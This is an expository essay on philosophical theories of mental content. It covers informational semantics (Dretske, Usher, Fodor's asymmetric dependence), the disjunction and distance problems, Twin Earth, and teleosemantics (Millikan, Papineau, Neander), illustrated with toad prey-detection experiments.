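# Information, inferential role and interpretation in theories of mental content

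## What fixes the content of a thought

Mental states are about things, a property philosophers call intentionality. Someone who looks at a red square on a white wall has an experience of a red square, and someone who believes that India is a democracy has a belief about India. The *content* of a mental state is what it represents. The experience represents something like "red square there", and the belief represents that India is a democracy. Psychosemantics is the theory of what contents mental states have and what gives them those contents.

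The two examples differ in how they are connected with the world. Light from the square reaches the eye and cells in the visual system respond, as they would to other red squares but not to a green circle. The experience may therefore be about a red square because red squares produce experiences like it. Democracy reflects no light, and people pick up the belief about India from newspapers, lessons and conversation. Two people may acquire it in entirely different ways, but both are ready to draw certain conclusions, for instance that India holds elections and that a government there can lose office. Perhaps the content of the belief comes from those conclusions. Much of psychosemantics consists of attempts to apply one of these two ideas to every mental state, or to combine them.

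### Contents and vehicles

The belief that India is a democracy is true if India is a democracy and false otherwise, and this is its truth-condition. Desires instead have conditions of satisfaction, so the desire for rain is satisfied if it rains. The philosopher David Chalmers counts both kinds of condition as contents in his 2021 lecture *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*. Ryder writes in his survey *Problems of representation II* (2009) that the standard view makes truth-conditions at least part of content.

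Many philosophers identify the content of a belief with a proposition, an abstract object that a belief, a hope and sentences in English and French can all share. On this view, belief, desire and hope are "propositional attitudes", different attitudes a person can take to the same proposition. How much "content" should cover beyond truth-conditions is partly a matter of choice. Ryder asks whether a sighted person, a blind person, a robot, a chimpanzee and a dog could all share the belief that a particular stop sign is red. Their inner states plainly differ, but it isn't obvious which differences are differences in content.

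The *vehicle* of a content is the physical or computational state that carries it, such as a pattern of firing in the visual cortex. The pattern that represents a red square is neither red nor square, so something has to connect the pattern to what it represents.

Most theories of content assume that the vehicles of thought form a language of thought: a system of inner symbols that combine into thoughts as words combine into sentences. The idea flourished in the Middle Ages, and the American philosopher Jerry Fodor revived it in 1975. Writers usually put the symbols in capitals, so that CAT is whatever inner symbol stands for cats. *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out Fodor's analysis of belief. A thinker believes that whales are mammals if and only if

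- there is an inner sentence S to which she stands in the belief relation, and
- S means that whales are mammals.

The analysis separates two questions. The first is why S is a belief and not a desire or a hope, and the answer is the role S plays in her reasoning and action, usually abbreviated by saying that S is in her "belief box". The second is why S means that whales are mammals, which is where psychosemantics begins. The assumption also simplifies the task, because a theorist who can explain what CAT, AND and the other simple symbols mean can then explain complex thoughts by how those symbols combine.

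Not everyone accepts that beliefs are stored as sentence-like symbols. Some philosophers think beliefs are more like maps, although the negation of a map is not a map, and people believe many negations. Daniel Dennett objected with the example of a chess program that, according to the designer of a rival program, "thinks it should get its queen out early". This description was useful for beating the program, but no symbol inside it had that meaning. Fodor answered that a tendency can be built into the way a system works, and that only the states that act as causes in its thinking need symbols.

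### Two questions about meaning

The term "psychosemantics" comes from Fodor's (1987) book *Psychosemantics*. It reflects an analogy with the semantics of languages, which Chalmers (2025) uses in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* to separate two questions. A semantic theory of arithmetical notation assigns addition to the sign "+". *Metasemantics* explains why "+" means addition, presumably because of the way a community uses the sign. The same division applies to minds. The claim that a certain neuron represents edges is semantic, and the claim that it does so because of causal connections between the neuron and edges is metasemantic. Strictly, the second inquiry should be called "psychometasemantics", but Chalmers finds that word unwieldy and, like most writers, uses "psychosemantics" for both.

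The disputes are mostly metasemantic. Two philosophers can agree that a belief is about India but give completely different accounts of why it is.

### Information and use

Chalmers divides the factors that might fix a mental state's content into upstream factors, which cause the state, and downstream factors, which the state causes.

The upstream resource for fixing content is *information*. A state carries information about X when it correlates with X under the relevant conditions. In Ryder's more exact wording, one fact carries the information that another obtains if it guarantees the other or makes it probable. The fact that the alcohol in a thermometer stands at 3.5 centimetres carries the information that the air is at 10°C. Likewise, the firing of an edge-detecting neuron carries the information that an edge of a certain orientation is in view. Smoke also carries information about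 fire, but it has no thoughts, so theorists of content add further conditions.

A theory of content can appeal to a state's *use*, meaning its downstream effects. Roughly, a state represents X when it drives further processing and behaviour directed at X. On one classic principle of this kind, a system desires that p if it acts in ways that would bring about p if its beliefs were true. Another principle concerns the symbol AND. A thinker who accepts P and accepts Q infers P AND Q, and from P AND Q she infers P and infers Q. This pattern of inference seems to be enough for AND to mean "and", and it is hard to see what in the environment the symbol could correlate with.

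Informational semantics bases a state's content on what the state reliably indicates, and teleosemantics adds the functions of the systems that produce or use it. Other theories appeal to how thoughts are used. Inferentialism appeals to the transitions a thinker makes between thoughts, while interpretivism assigns whatever beliefs and desires best rationalize what the subject does. Another school starts from conscious experience, often without trying to explain it in physical terms. Chalmers reports a widespread belief that neither information nor use is enough alone. Information explains the content of perception well but explains thoughts about addition or democracy badly. Use explains those thoughts better but often leaves open which of several contents a state has.

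### Twin Earth

Correlations link thoughts to the world, while transitions between thoughts happen inside the thinker. It therefore matters a good deal whether content depends on anything outside the thinker. In 1975, Hilary Putnam published the best-known argument that it does.

Putnam's story, as *Narrow Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, retells it, takes place around 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry of water. Oscar lives on Earth and uses the word "water" competently. Far away is Twin Earth, which matches Earth molecule for molecule and has its own exact duplicate of Oscar, with one exception: wherever Earth has H₂O, Twin Earth has XYZ, a substance with a different microstructure and similar observable properties. Putnam argued that Twin Oscar's word "water" does not refer to water, since he has never seen any, drunk any or talked about any. Other philosophers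 extended the argument from words to thoughts. Oscar believes that water is wet; Twin Oscar has a belief that plays the same part in his life, but it is about XYZ. The two are alike on the inside, so the inside cannot settle what they are thinking about. (Human bodies consist largely of water, which spoils the duplication. Putnam's other cases, such as a switch of beeches and elms, avoid that problem.)

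A *narrow* content depends only on the thinker's intrinsic properties, so any exact duplicate of the thinker must share it. A *wide* (or broad) content depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. Tyler Burge argued in 1979 that those surroundings include other people. He imagined a patient who falsely believes that he has arthritis in his thigh, when arthritis affects only joints. If the patient's community had used "arthritis" for rheumatoid ailments in general, he could have been the same in every intrinsic respect but had a different belief, possibly a true one.

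Burge concludes that nearly all content is wide. Gabriel Segal disagrees, citing concepts such as phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought explained burning. Phlogiston does not exist, so it could not contribute to the concept's content, yet people reasoned and acted with the concept. Segal suggests that the concept of water may likewise explain reasoning and action without depending on anything outside the thinker.

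Some philosophers take a middle position and accept both kinds of content. In support of this view, Fodor argued that beliefs cause behaviour through their contents, and that what a thing can cause depends on its intrinsic features. Duplicates therefore have the same causal powers, so they must share some content that causes their behaviour. Burge replied that people often classify causes by their normal setting. For example, a heart differs from an organ that pumps waste, even if a surgeon could successfully replace one with the other.

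Chalmers also accepts both, and his version shows how they could fit together. He associates the concept of water with a *primary intension*, a function that takes a way the world might turn out to be and gives what the concept would pick out if the world were that way. The function yields H₂O if the world is like Earth and XYZ if it is like Twin Earth. Both Oscars have the same function in their heads, but it yields different results because their planets differ. This leaves a hard question about how thoughts get their truth-conditions for anyone who appeals to inference alone. Inference leads from one mental state to another, but a truth-condition concerns the world, so something else has to connect the two.

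### Four tests for a theory

Ryder thinks a theory of content should not imply that people are radically mistaken about what they and others are thinking. If a theorist claimed that every mental state has the content that Bozo is a clown, without convincingly explaining why everyone had been so wrong, Ryder would say that the claim was false or that the theorist had changed the subject. Philosophers of mind also make four demands that are more specific.

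A theory of mental content must allow for mistaken thoughts. On a dark night, a cow can cause someone to think HORSE. If a symbol meant whatever causes it, HORSE would apply to that cow and the thought would be true, so this kind of mistake would be impossible.

A theory of content must also assign determinate contents. W. V. Quine noticed that wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached rabbit parts, so a state that correlates with one correlates with the other. Theories of use face a similar problem, since one can easily permute the contents of many representations without changing any inference among them. Philosophers dispute how determinate contents are, but a theory that cannot distinguish rabbits from their parts misses a distinction that people draw easily.

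Another test of a theory of content is its scope, which is why the opening examples include both a red square and a democracy. An account of perception may be correct about perception without covering most of what people think about.

Finally, a theory must explain content without presupposing it. The height of a thermometer's column means 10°C to the person reading it only because she can already think about temperature. If her thoughts got their content in the same way, they would need a reader too, and so on without end. Fodor therefore required, according to *Has content been naturalized?*, that a theory avoid expressions like "refers to" and "means that". This requirement is harder to meet when the theory must also account for error. Saying that HORSE means whatever causes it in good conditions would deal with the case of the cow, but it is circular if "good" just means "such that only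 horses cause it".

### A project that stalled and restarted

In his lecture, Chalmers says that philosophers in the 1970s concentrated on meaning in language. As more of them came to think that linguistic meaning rests on mental content, they turned to the mind, and by the 1980s the attempt to explain intentionality in natural terms was among the most active programmes in philosophy. He says the programme "suddenly ground to a halt" in the mid-1990s and made relatively little progress for two decades.

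He thinks the theories failed because each tried to cover all mental states. Causal and teleological theories were promising for perception but seemed hopeless for thoughts about democracy, mathematics and education. Inferentialism and interpretivism worked better for those thoughts, but when applied to all mental states they left content highly indeterminate.

Gualtiero asked philosophers whether the project had failed in a Brains Blog post, *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, and their replies split. Ken Aizawa knew of no major developments since 1993. Ryder said that teleosemantics was doing well and named Karen Neander and Nicholas Shea among those working on it. Chalmers begins his account of the revival with later books by Neander, Shea and others, so the halt may have been less complete than he suggests. Frances Egan doubts that a naturalistic theory of content is available or needed.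 In her Brains Blog precis of *Deflating Mental Representation*, she treats content as a gloss that theorists put on causal processes for their own explanatory purposes.

On Chalmers's account, philosophers stopped expecting one theory to explain all mental content. Neander's *A Mark of the Mental* (2017) offered a teleological theory of perceptual representation and left concepts for later work. Others then built on theories of this kind, producing two-tier theories in which the contents of thoughts depend on a first tier of basic contents, mostly perceptual. The theory of perception then doesn't have to explain how people can think about democracy. The theory of thought also gains some fixed points, because it can no longer allow permutations that change what perceptual experiences represent. Chalmers has a stake in this account, having defended a two-tier view himself, and he concedes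 that any convergence on such views may be an illusion of perspective. Two-tier theorists also disagree about what fixes the contents of the second tier. Robert Williams appeals to interpretation in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020), while Chalmers appeals to inference.

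## Content from information

Informational semantics treats inner states rather like thermometers, which indicate the temperature because they depend on it. The American philosopher Fred Dretske worked out a detailed version in his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. The main difficulty has been that an inner state depends on many things but represents only some of them.

### Dretske's definition

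Dretske started from the mathematical theory of communication, which Claude Shannon developed to measure how much information a channel transmits. When a fair die lands, one outcome replaces six equally likely possibilities, and the theory counts this as log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. Engineers mostly need averages of such amounts. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, explains that he wanted to know what a particular signal conveys, and nobody can average the news that a grandmother has had a stroke with the news that a daughter is getting married. On his definition, a signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

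- the probability that s is F, given r and k, is 1, and
- the probability that s is F, given k alone, is less than 1.

Here k stands for whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. Suppose a chess player learns that her opponent's knight is not on a certain square. If she already knows that the knight could only have moved to that square or one other, she also receives the information that it is on the other square. Someone without that knowledge receives less information from the same message.

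The probabilities must reflect laws rather than coincidences. If two rooms happen to be at the same temperature, a thermometer in one carries no information about the temperature of the other, because its reading would have been the same even if the other room had been colder.

Dretske's requirement of a probability of 1 is demanding, and Suppes, in *Probability and information*, thinks it is a mistake, though not one fatal to the general plan. Dretske required it partly because, with a threshold of 0.9, a signal could carry the information that s is F (probability 0.91) and the information that s is G (also 0.91) without carrying the information that s is both. Information could also be lost along a chain. If B has a probability of 0.91 given C, and A has a probability of 0.91 given B, then A may fall below 0.9 given C, even though each link meets the threshold. Dretske thought that information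 about an original should survive perfect copying, which he called the xerox principle. He also wanted information to be good enough for knowledge. Someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones doesn't know that it is red, and it is hard to see how any higher percentage below 100% would change that.

So nothing can carry the information that s is F unless s is F. Dretske accepted this, remarking that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. But thoughts can be false, so the content of a thought can't simply be the information it carries at the time.

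### Cows, and horses at dusk

Suppose a certain brain state, COW, usually occurs when a person sees a cow, sometimes occurs when she sees a horse at dusk, and never occurs otherwise.

| What she is looking at | Share of occasions | How often COW then occurs | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cow | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| A horse at dusk | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Anything else | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

COW occurs on 0.10 of all occasions, so P(cow | COW) = 0.09 / 0.10 = 0.9. Because this is less than 1, COW does not carry the information that a cow is present. But P(cow or horse at dusk | COW) = 1, and the prior probability was 0.15, so by Dretske's definition COW carries the information that there is a cow or a horse at dusk. If this were the content of COW, she would make no mistake when a horse at dusk triggered it.

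This is the disjunction problem, which Fodor made famous in 1984. Real disjunctions would be far longer than this one. Ryder points out that a visual state's disjunction would have to include dreams and interference with the retina. Some of the unwanted causes don't involve error. The thought of a bone can make someone think of dogs, but DOG doesn't mean "dog or thought of a bone".

One response is to take some conditions for granted. A voltmeter carries information about voltage only if one ignores the possibility that its spring has weakened. Dretske calls such background assumptions channel conditions, and he gives departures from them a probability of 0. If daylight is a channel condition for COW, the horses at dusk are excluded from the calculation and P(cow | COW) rises to 1. But a theorist must justify choosing daylight without presupposing what COW means, and Ryder points out that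 recognizing tubas may require good light while recognizing stars requires darkness.

### The learning period

Dretske explains false belief by the way people acquire concepts. A teacher shows a child birds and other things, and corrects her, until some structure in her head responds consistently to the information that something is a bird. From then on, the structure means "bird". If she later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the aeroplane has triggered a structure that developed to carry different information, and her belief is false. Dretske compares the structure to blue ink on a map. Blue ink means water because map-makers use it to carry information about water, and it still means water when one of them puts it in the wrong place.

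Teaching a child the concept of water raises a complication, because every sample that carries the information "this is water" also carries the information "this contains oxygen atoms". Dretske replies that the concept she learns depends on which properties of the samples cause her response. One can find out which properties these are by showing her rust, which contains oxygen but isn't water.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* sets out two objections from Fodor. The first is that learning has no clear end. Children use a word both rightly and wrongly for a long time, and no obvious point separates the uses that fix its meaning from the uses that can be mistaken. The second objection applies even if there is such a point. If all the lessons about cows take place in daylight, a horse seen at dusk just before the last lesson would have triggered COW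 as readily as one seen at dusk afterwards. It is therefore just as accurate to say that the child learned to respond to anything that is either a cow or a horse at dusk. Appealing to the teacher's intention to teach her about cows would explain the content of the child's thoughts by the content of the teacher's.

Dretske's test with rust doesn't help here. If the child were shown a horse at dusk, she would sometimes respond, which suggests that she is sensitive to properties that are not unique to cows.

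The philosopher Jesse Prinz ignores what would have happened and counts only what actually caused the thinker to acquire the concept. On his view, as Ryder describes it, someone who learned her concept from monarch butterflies makes a mistake when she applies it to a viceroy, a similar-looking species. This excludes the horses at dusk if none appeared in the lessons. But every lesson took place in good light and produced images on the child's retina, so the concept's history doesn't explain why COW doesn't mean "cow in good light" or "cow-shaped image".

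### Can statistics pick out the cow?

Other informational theorists drop the requirement of a probability of 1. Sober, Shapiro and Roche (2018), in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, observe that misrepresentation is obviously possible if a belief's content is whatever it positively correlates with. In the example, COW correlates with cows and can still occur without one. However, it also correlates with horses at dusk, which raise its probability from 0.1 to 0.2, so something must select one of these correlates as the content.

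The psychologist Marius Usher proposed a selection rule in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001). A concept represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it, according to a measure that Usher takes from Shannon's theory. For a state R and a class of objects X, the measure is log₂ [P(R | X) / P(R)], which compares how often R occurs in the presence of X with how often it occurs overall. The scores for COW are

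- cow: log₂ (0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 3.17 bits
- horse at dusk: log₂ (0.2 / 0.1) = 1 bit
- cow or horse at dusk: log₂ (0.667 / 0.1) ≈ 2.74 bits

Cows trigger COW best, so a horse that triggers it produces a mistake, as it should. Usher's second condition is that R must make X more probable than any of the thinker's other states does. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, illustrate this with a state that responds to all mammals. Even if dogs trigger this state best, it doesn't represent dogs, because a dog is more probable given the specialized state DOG.

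The rule also allows for frequent error. If horses at dusk made up half of all occasions, they would cause more occurrences of COW than cows do (0.10 against 0.09). But cows would trigger COW at a rate of 0.9 and horses at 0.2, so COW would still represent cows. Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, gives the example of a vulnerable animal whose state for danger mostly occurs when no danger is near. He considers such mistakes a normal result of noisy processing in the brain.

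The arithmetic that excludes the disjunction also excludes "cow". The rate for a disjunction is a weighted average of the rates for its members, so it can't exceed the highest of those rates. The rate for cows is likewise an average over different kinds of encounter with cows. Suppose that half of the cows are nearby in good light and trigger COW every time, while the other half trigger it at a rate of 0.8. The overall rate is still 0.9, but "cow nearby in good light" scores log₂ (1 / 0.1), or about 3.32 bits, which is higher than the score for "cow". Ryder calls this the problem of ideal epistemic conditions. In this case, Usher's measure gives the right answer only if someone has already removed the narrower candidates.

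Robert Rupert rules out contents like "cow nearby in good light" and "cow or horse at dusk" by considering only natural kinds, such as species and chemical substances. This is an improvement, but the theory then covers only concepts of natural kinds, and odd cases remain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a small child who has often heard the question "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" but has rarely recognized a pig. If questions count as a kind, her PIG symbol would mean the question, because the question triggers it more reliably than pigs do.

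Artiga and Sebastián raise a problem that restricting the candidates to natural kinds doesn't solve. Droneflies are harmless but look like honeybees, so predators that avoid bees avoid them too. When droneflies are common, bees may evolve to look less like typical bees, so that a predator's state responds to droneflies more reliably than to bees. Under Usher's rule, the state would then represent droneflies. But droneflies are food, and a predator that represented them as such would have no reason to stay away. Artiga and Sebastián also object that killing some bees could change what the state represents. This objection seems weaker, because the rule depends on how reliably each insect triggers the state, not on how common the insect is. The predator's behaviour is better evidence against the rule, and it suggests that content depends partly on what a state is for, as theories based on biological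 function maintain.

### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor looked for a difference between cows and horses that didn't depend on frequencies or lessons. Horses at dusk trigger COW because they look like cows, whereas cows don't trigger COW because they look like horses at dusk. He turned this difference into a theory in 1987 and revised it several times. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formulation, applied to this case, COW means "cow" if

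1. it is a law that cows cause COW;
2. whenever something other than a cow actually causes COW, its power to do so depends on the power of cows to do so, and not the other way round;
3. this dependence holds at the time, and isn't just a matter of which link came first.

Suppose the thinker gets better glasses and horses at dusk no longer trigger COW. Cows still do, so their triggering COW doesn't depend on horses doing so. Now suppose that cows no longer trigger COW. Horses at dusk presumably stop triggering it too, since they did so only by being mistaken for cows. The dependence runs one way, as the second clause requires. The disjunctive law that cows or horses at dusk cause COW also depends on the law about cows. The third clause rules out cases like Pavlov's dogs, in which a bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so earlier, but salivation doesn't mean "food".

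The result for horses depends on how we imagine cows losing their power to trigger COW. Suppose that every cow changes its appearance overnight. A horse at dusk still looks the way cows used to look, so it still triggers COW, and its power to do this didn't depend on the cows' power. Fodor gets the right answer if the change happens inside the thinker instead, so that she stops responding to the old appearance. But it is hard to justify choosing this change over the other without assuming that COW is about cows and that she uses their appearance to identify them.

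Several critics have made a related complaint. COW is some neurochemical event, so one would expect many things to be able to cause it independently of cows. If horses cause it only because cows do, the natural explanation is that the thinker mistakes horses for cows and COW means "cow". But this explanation relies on the meaning that the theory was supposed to explain.

A microelectrode in the right place could also trigger COW whether or not cows did, which violates the second clause. Fodor replied that his conditions are sufficient for content but not necessary, so his theory doesn't apply to such a case. Ryder thinks the theory may then apply to nothing, since an electrode could probably trigger any symbol. *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* similarly argues that Fodor can't rely on hypothetical thinkers who satisfy his conditions and must ask whether the symbols of actual thinkers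 satisfy them.

### The cow and its image

Even when someone correctly identifies a cow, COW has a series of causes. Light from the cow forms an image on the retina, the image produces activity in the visual system, and this activity produces COW. The distance problem is to explain why COW is about the cow and not the image. It differs from the disjunction problem because the cow and the image are both present, and nobody has made a mistake.

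Statistical theories tend to imply that a representation such as COW is about the retinal image rather than the cow. Suppose that COW occurs exactly when a certain kind of retinal image occurs, and that cows produce such an image 90 per cent of the time. Then P(COW | image) is 1, and the image scores 3.32 bits against the cow's 3.17. In *Information and Metacognition*, Sebastián and Artiga find the same problem inside the brain. When someone sees a red object moving, an earlier state that represents motion helps to produce a later state that represents the red moving object. The object causes the later state through the earlier one, so the later state should normally correlate with the earlier one at least as well as with the object. Usher's first condition therefore gives no reason to say that she is seeing the object rather than representing a state of her own brain.

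The asymmetric dependence theory has this problem too. If cows changed their appearance, they would stop causing COW, but the kind of image they used to produce would still cause it. If that kind of image stopped causing COW, cows would stop causing it as well. The link between cows and COW therefore depends on the link between the image and COW, so the theory implies that COW means the image.

Fodor answers that no single kind of image is involved, since people can come to believe that there is a tuba nearby by seeing it, hearing it or reading a report in any language they understand. The list of sensory stimulations that could trigger TUBA is open-ended. Fodor holds that an open-ended disjunction can't figure in a law but tubas can, so TUBA is about tubas. Adams and Aizawa (1997), in *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections*, dispute this reasoning. The variety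 of routes creates a separate difficulty, because there may be no fundamental link on which all the others depend. If one breaks the link between TUBA and the look of a tuba, the sound may still trigger TUBA, and vice versa.

Ryder also notices that the answer works only for beliefs. Simple perceptual states don't have endlessly many routes leading to them. A hardwired edge detector responds to certain patterns of receptor activity, and perhaps Fodor should accept that it represents those patterns. This would be awkward, because informational semantics ought to explain cases like edge detectors best.

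### Edges, democracy, numbers and unicorns

Informational semantics still suits edges and colours better than most things people think about, because states of the visual system vary with them from moment to moment, largely regardless of what the perceiver believes. Colours are less straightforward than edges because some philosophers deny that physical objects have them. If they are right, colour experiences respond reliably to the way surfaces reflect light but represent properties that nothing has. Angela Mendelovici argues that a theory of content shouldn't exclude this kind of reliable misrepresentation, even if it turns out not to occur.

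Fodor can extend his answer about tubas to democracy by saying that a person's teachers, newspapers and political theories only maintain the connection between her DEMOCRACY symbol and democracies, and are not part of what the symbol means. But it is doubtful that the connection is always with democracies. Someone who relies on a government newspaper may think DEMOCRACY whenever the paper uses the word, in which case her symbol depends more closely on the paper's choice of words than on any form of government.

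Information also can't distinguish between properties that necessarily go together. Every equilateral triangle is equiangular, so a signal that carries the information that a triangle has equal sides also carries the information that it has equal angles. But a pupil may believe that a triangle has equal sides without believing that it has equal angles. According to Ryder, informational theorists usually respond that the two concepts play different roles in her thinking, and some treat those roles as a second, narrow kind of content.

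Dretske's definition gives no content for numbers. The probability that 7 + 5 = 12 is 1 before any signal arrives, so his second clause fails and nothing can carry the information that 7 + 5 = 12. The symbol NOT also has nothing in the environment to respond to, since negation doesn't cause anything. Causal theorists usually repeat Fodor's reply about electrodes, which is that the conditions in their theories are sufficient but not necessary, and say that symbols like these get their meanings in some other way, perhaps from their role in inference. This is a large concession in the case of NOT, because people use it in thoughts on every subject, including the thought that there is no cow in the field.

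Unicorns would be causes if they existed, so an informational theorist has more ways to explain how UNICORN represents them. Laws can hold between properties that nothing has, so a theory based on laws can claim that unicorns would cause UNICORN. One version of Fodor's theory can't use this reply, because it also requires that some of the symbols have actually been caused by the things they represent. The reply also doesn't extend to Vulcan, a planet that astronomers once believed in, because the laws relate properties and not individuals. Dretske suggested that UNICORN is a complex symbol, composed of simpler ones such as HORSE and HORN that do carry information. But a horse with a horn glued to its head is not a unicorn. Ryder considers the general strategy unpromising, since philosophers have rarely managed to define ordinary concepts and people can refer to a kind of thing without knowing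 what distinguishes it from others.

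## Content from biological function

A predator's inner state that warns it of bees is there to protect the predator from stings, even if droneflies reliably trigger it too. Teleosemantics develops this idea using the biological notion of function, on which the function of the heart is to pump blood. A heart that can't pump still has that function but fails to perform it. If inner states also have functions, some of their failures may be misrepresentations.

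### Functions from selection

Teleosemanticists usually explain functions by history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* quotes a definition that Karen Neander proposed for physiology in 1991. In simplified form, a part of an organism has the function of doing Z if

- parts of the same type did Z in the organism's ancestors, which helped the ancestors to pass on their genes, and
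- natural selection favoured the genes for such parts because the parts did Z.

Hearts thump as they pump blood, but Collier (2018), in *Seeing Past Causes*, points out that silent hearts would have raised an animal's fitness just as much. So selection favoured hearts for pumping, not for thumping. A diseased heart still has the function of pumping because it descends from hearts that were selected for pumping. If its function were whatever it can do now, it could never malfunction.

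Traits can also lose their functions. A penguin's flippers descend from wings but are no longer for flying, so some theorists hold that only recent selection determines a trait's function. Many also hold that processes much faster than evolution, such as learning, can give rise to functions. When an animal repeats a movement because it brought food last time, learning has kept the movement for its effect, much as natural selection keeps an organ. Teleosemantics needs something like this to account for concepts such as TUBA, because nobody inherits them.

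### Which effect is the function?

Dretske adopted a teleological theory in 1986, according to which a state represents what it has the function of indicating. His test case was an ocean bacterium that can't live with much oxygen. Tiny magnets inside it, called magnetosomes, pull it towards magnetic north and therefore down into sediment that contains little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet above the bacteria, they swim upwards and die. This looks like misrepresentation if the function of the magnetosomes is to indicate where there is little oxygen. But one could equally say that their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they have done correctly. Selection favoured both, since the bacteria avoided oxygen by following the field.

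Neander describes a gene that alters an antelope's haemoglobin. The antelope takes up more oxygen, so it can climb to higher ground, where it finds richer summer pasture and becomes healthier. Each of these effects helped the gene to spread. Similarly, a frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, and so catches flies and gets fed. Detecting small dark things and finding food are both part of the history that explains why frogs have the visual states they do, so saying that a state's content depends on its function isn't enough to settle what that content is.

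### Millikan on the users of a signal

The American philosopher Ruth Millikan thinks of a representation as a message between a *producer*, which makes it, and a *consumer*, which responds to it. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps its tail on the water and the beavers nearby dive. For Millikan, what the splash means depends on what diving does for beavers, which is to help them escape. In the past, diving in response to a splash helped them only when there was danger at that place and time, so the splash means that there is danger there and then.

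Millikan calls danger a "Normal" condition for the success of the consumers. She capitalizes the word to mean the conditions under which the response was historically beneficial, however rare they were. The same method works for more complicated signals. Honeybees perform a dance whose direction and length vary with the direction and distance of nectar, and other bees fly accordingly. They find nectar in the usual way only if a certain rule connects dances with places, and that rule gives each dance its content.

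The producer and the consumer can also be parts of one animal. A frog's visual system produces a state, and the mechanism that shoots out its tongue consumes that state. Shooting out the tongue helped ancestral frogs survive only when there was food in front of them. So the state means that frog food is in front of the frog, and a frog that snaps at a lead pellet misrepresents the pellet as food.

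In *Teleosemantics* (2016), David Papineau, a British philosopher who developed a similar theory at the same time as Millikan, gives a general formula. If a consumer has the biological purpose of achieving an end E, and responds to a state R with behaviour B, then R represents the condition C that ensures that B leads to E. Vervet monkeys, for instance, look up (B) when they hear a particular alarm call (R), which helps them to survive (E) if an eagle is overhead (C). Papineau argues that the call would still mean "eagle" even if most calls were caused by clouds and aeroplanes, because looking up at a cloud is wasted effort and the call persists only because of the occasions when there is an eagle. He compares this to sperm, whose purpose is to fertilize an egg although nearly all of them die without doing so.

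This deals with the nervous animal whose danger signal is usually false, without appealing to ideal viewing conditions. But catching a fly would do a frog no good without other things, such as oxygen and gravity. Defenders of Millikan reply that only conditions that vary with the state belong to its content, and oxygen is there whether or not the frog sees anything. But the frog also needs the fly to be free of disease and no crow to be waiting nearby. Does its state mean "uninfected food with no crow nearby"? According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan answers that a state could have this content only if the visual system were sensitive to signs of infection or of crows, which it isn't. This answer seems incomplete, because a small dark shape raises the probability of uninfected food as well as the probability of food. It also appeals to what the producer can detect, whereas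 many readers took her original theory to derive content from the consumer alone.

The philosopher Paul Pietroski invented a species, the kimu, to show that Millikan's theory can give an implausible result. The kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. These kimu enjoy the state, so they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because the climbers avoid them. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are fewer snorf in that direction. But a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and would happily walk towards a red flag in the middle of a group of them. Millikan accepts the result. She argues that a state need not represent what causes it, since a tortoise can recognize food although it can't see nutritional value. Carolyn Price adds that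 avoiding predators is a better reason for climbing a hill than looking at something red. It isn't obvious, though, that a creature's thoughts must include the best reason for what it does.

### Neander on the causes of a perceptual state

Neander bases the content of perception on how perceptual systems produce their states. She observes that a system can have the function of responding to something, where responding to it means being caused by it to do something else. Human visual systems, for example, may have the function of going into a certain state in response to red. On her theory, a state R of a perceptual system S represents C, and not some intermediate cause between C and R, if

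1. selection favoured S for producing R in response to C; and
2. in case selection also favoured S for producing R in response to the intermediate cause, it did so because this was a means of producing R in response to C, and not the other way round.

The kimu then represent red. Red things caused the state in their ancestors, whereas the absence of snorf never caused it, and selection can't favour a system for a response it never had. The danger from snorf explains why the response spread, but Neander treats that danger as background to the content, not part of it. For the same reason, infected flies and crows cause no difficulty.

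Neander's book *A Mark of the Mental* tests this condition in detail on an animal whose visual system neuroscientists know well.

### Toads and worms

In experiments that began in the 1960s, the German zoologist Jörg-Peter Ewert moved simple shapes past hungry toads and counted how often they turned towards each shape as if to catch it. When a strip moved lengthwise, like a crawling worm, the toads turned towards it more often the longer it was. They rarely or never did so when the same strip stood upright, at right angles to its direction of movement. Small squares also attracted toads, but large ones made them crouch or turn away.

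Ewert also recorded from cells in the toad's brain. T5.2 cells, in a visual area called the optic tectum, respond to these shapes in much the same order of preference as the toad does, and their firing helps to trigger prey-catching. According to Collier, T5.1 cells, also in the tectum, excite the T5.2 cells, and TH3 cells inhibit them. Roughly, lengthening a shape along its path increases the excitation, and extending it across its path increases the inhibition. This explains why a toad with damage to the region containing TH3 cells may try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own legs.

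Neander concludes that the firing of T5.2 cells represents something small, elongated and moving. The cells aren't sensitive to nutrition, so selection can't have favoured them for responding to it. Ewert and colleagues found that toads also try to catch a red earthworm species they find distasteful, and that this worm makes T5.2 cells fire as other worms do. By Millikan's method the content is food, because catching long, moving things helped ancestral toads only when the things were edible. So if the cells fire at something small, elongated and moving that isn't food, they misrepresent it on Millikan's theory but not on Neander's.

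| What sets off the cells | If they mean "food" | If they mean "small, elongated and moving" |
|---|---|---|
| An edible worm | Correct | Correct |
| A strip of card moving lengthwise | Mistaken | Correct |
| A distasteful red earthworm | Mistaken | Correct |
| A hand, after damage to the brain | Mistaken | Mistaken |

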